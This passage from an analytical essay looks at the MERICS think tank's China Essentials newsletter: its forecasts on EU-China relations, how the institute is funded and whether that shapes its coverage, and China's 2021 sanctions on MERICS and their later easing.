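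That half of the forecast was partly right. Rare earths, which European factories also need, were on Washington's list for the Trump-Xi summit in spring 2026, and the EU was not a party to those talks. MERICS had also predicted that China would offer Europe no meaningful concessions, and Merz came home without any on the main economic disputes.

But European governments were also dealing with Beijing on their own, a second problem for Brussels that MERICS mentioned only briefly as "political fragmentation". The leaders of Germany, Britain, Finland and Ireland went to China in the first two months of 2026. Foreign minister Wang Yi made Budapest his first European stop of the year and called Hungary a "stellar example" of a new kind of international relations, according to CFR's *China in Europe* (2026). With national leaders so willing to meet it separately, Beijing hardly needed a truce with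 Washington to bypass Brussels.

In trade, the EU was in a weak position but not "sidelined", as Beijing was clearly paying attention to what it did. BMW was negotiating with the European Commission, not with Berlin, over EU tariffs on its Chinese-made Minis. The law firm Steptoe reported in *China Imposes Export Bans on European Companies in Retaliation Against EU Sanctions* (2026) that Beijing had answered EU sanctions with measures of its own, and warned that wider Chinese measures could hamper Europe's plans to modernise its defences.

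In the special issue, Seiwert advised Europe to find partners beyond the United States and to be able to withstand pressure from "all major powers". By contrast, in March 2021 MERICS wrote approvingly about coordination between Europe and "likeminded partners", above all the new Biden administration. The newsletter's viewpoint is therefore European rather than simply Western, and has become more so since Trump returned to office.

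### Who pays for the newsletter

Stiftung Mercator is the sole shareholder of MERICS. The foundation says its money comes from the Schmidt family. According to MERICS's *Advisory Board* page, it committed 33 million euros to the institute for 2013 to 2023 and was the only funder until 2018, after which MERICS began to look for others. The foundation has promised another 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028, or 2.4 million a year, compared with about 3 million a year before.

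The institute's budget in 2024 was just under 4 million euros, of which the foundation provided 52.6 percent, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page. The same year, the German government began giving the institute 500,000 euros a year. MERICS also had 56 members, 32 public and 24 private, who together paid about 240,000 euros. The private members contributed only about 3 percent of the budget, so companies have little financial influence over MERICS through their memberships.

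The Lobbyregister gives more detail for 2025, including what the public money was for.

| Funder | Amount in 2025 (euros) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stiftung Mercator | About 2.14 million | General support |
| German Foreign Office | 470,000 | General support under the government's 2023 China strategy |
| German research ministry | 160,000 to 170,000 | Research on innovation, critical technologies and military use of civilian research |
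| British Foreign Office | 150,000 to 160,000 | Research on clean energy, and a confidential project |
| European Commission | 40,000 to 50,000 | Building independent knowledge of China in Europe |

The audited accounts in Dr. Wassermann Audit's *Bestätigungsvermerk* show total income of about 3.9 million euros for 2025. The foundation therefore still paid for more than half of the institute's work, and the four public funders in the table for about a fifth. MERICS made a loss of about 348,000 euros, its second in a row, and ended the year with roughly 465,000 euros of its own capital, so it can't easily afford to lose a large funder.

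MERICS's *Governance* page lists rules meant to prevent funders from using that position. MERICS keeps sole editorial control, refuses money from anyone who wants to decide its findings, and does not lobby on specific legislation. Brown's call for stronger trade defence complies with the last rule because it names no law. But the page also shows how close MERICS is to the German government. The head of the Foreign Office's Asia and Pacific division sits on its advisory board, and the Foreign Office is its largest public funder. Huotari is also one of 15 German representatives on the official German-Chinese Dialogue Forum, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Mikko Huotari* profile.

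The newsletter judged Merz more mildly than Merkel and Scholz, but this is weak evidence that German government funding influenced its coverage. The verdict on Merz was the only one of the three that MERICS published after Berlin began paying part of the institute's general costs in 2024. However, MERICS disclosed that the Foreign Office was already among the sponsors of its projects in 2023, the year the newsletter accused Scholz of business as usual.

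Funding is more likely to affect which subjects MERICS covers. For example, the research ministry pays it to track China's progress in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology. A government that wants to know how fast a competitor is advancing will tend to get research about competition, which may be one reason the newsletter has so much on industrial policy and so little on AI safety. The confidential British project is a more basic problem, because outsiders can't judge whether it overlaps with anything in the newsletter.

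### The Chinese sanctions

On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and a security body over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. China retaliated the same day with sanctions on ten people and four organisations in Europe, including MERICS. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) accused them all of harming China's sovereignty and interests and of maliciously spreading "lies and disinformation".

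The ministry accused the institute, not the newsletter. It cited no MERICS publication and gave no example of a false statement. The choice of MERICS surprised some observers. The China Project's *Editor's note for Friday, March 26, 2021* (2021) pointed out that MERICS was not known for prominent research on the Uyghurs, unlike Adrian Zenz, a German scholar on the same list.

In its reply, MERICS (2021) regretted the decision, rejected the allegations and promised to continue with fact-based analysis and dialogue. In a statement on the website of SWP, a Berlin think tank, directors of other European research institutes objected that sanctions on independent researchers would damage both analysis and relations with China. Hundreds of academics signed another statement of support, Liu (2021) reported for Voice of America in *Scholars Rally to Defend Colleagues Sanctioned by Beijing*.

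MERICS's *China Briefing* (2021), dated 25 March, has the same sections as China Essentials and is apparently the same newsletter under another name. Its top story, on the sanctions, describes China's response as an "asymmetric escalation" that could backfire. It mentions "four entities in the EU" without disclosing that MERICS is one of them. The newsletter handled the story badly, because readers needed to know that this judgement, even if it was sound, came from one of the targets.

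But Beijing's charge of disinformation doesn't fit the newsletter well. The same issue describes China's recent financial reforms as "positive indications" of Beijing's resolve. In June 2023, the newsletter ran a long interview with the MERICS analyst Vincent Brussee on Western myths about China's social credit system. Brussee explained that no part of the system scores every citizen to control them. One blacklist bars people who defy court orders to repay debts from high-speed trains, but some China watchers had described it as a ban on all trains. Brussee also thought that a Dutch scandal over the tax authority's illegal algorithms and blacklists was in some ways closer to the myth than the Chinese system was. MERICS has made mistakes about China, such as its claim about Meng Wanzhou and Huawei, but an institute trying to spread lies about the country would be unlikely to publish this interview.

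The sanctions made research in China much harder. The ministry's statement bans only the listed individuals and their families from entering the country, but Huotari could not travel there either. Beijing seems to have reconsidered quite early. Lo's *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'* reports that a former Chinese ambassador discussed the sanctions with MERICS in November 2021, but the EU was renewing its own sanctions at the time. China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament in the spring of 2025, but MERICS stayed on the list, as Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) noted that May. In July 2025 Beijing at least partly eased the sanctions on MERICS, and Huotari travelled to China again.

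The loss of access probably affected the newsletter less than it affected longer research. China Update relied on published media reports before the sanctions, and China Essentials still draws mainly on official documents and the press. The easing hasn't made the newsletter's coverage noticeably less critical of Beijing. Four months later, MERICS was writing about China's "chokehold" on rare earths, and in February 2026 about its "hollow promise" to consumers.

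A visit by the director is also far from normal working conditions. In June 2026 MERICS held a workshop in Berlin for academics, journalists and people from industry and think tanks on the risks of studying China. That October, ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026) announced the resulting report, which recommends ways to do such research safely.
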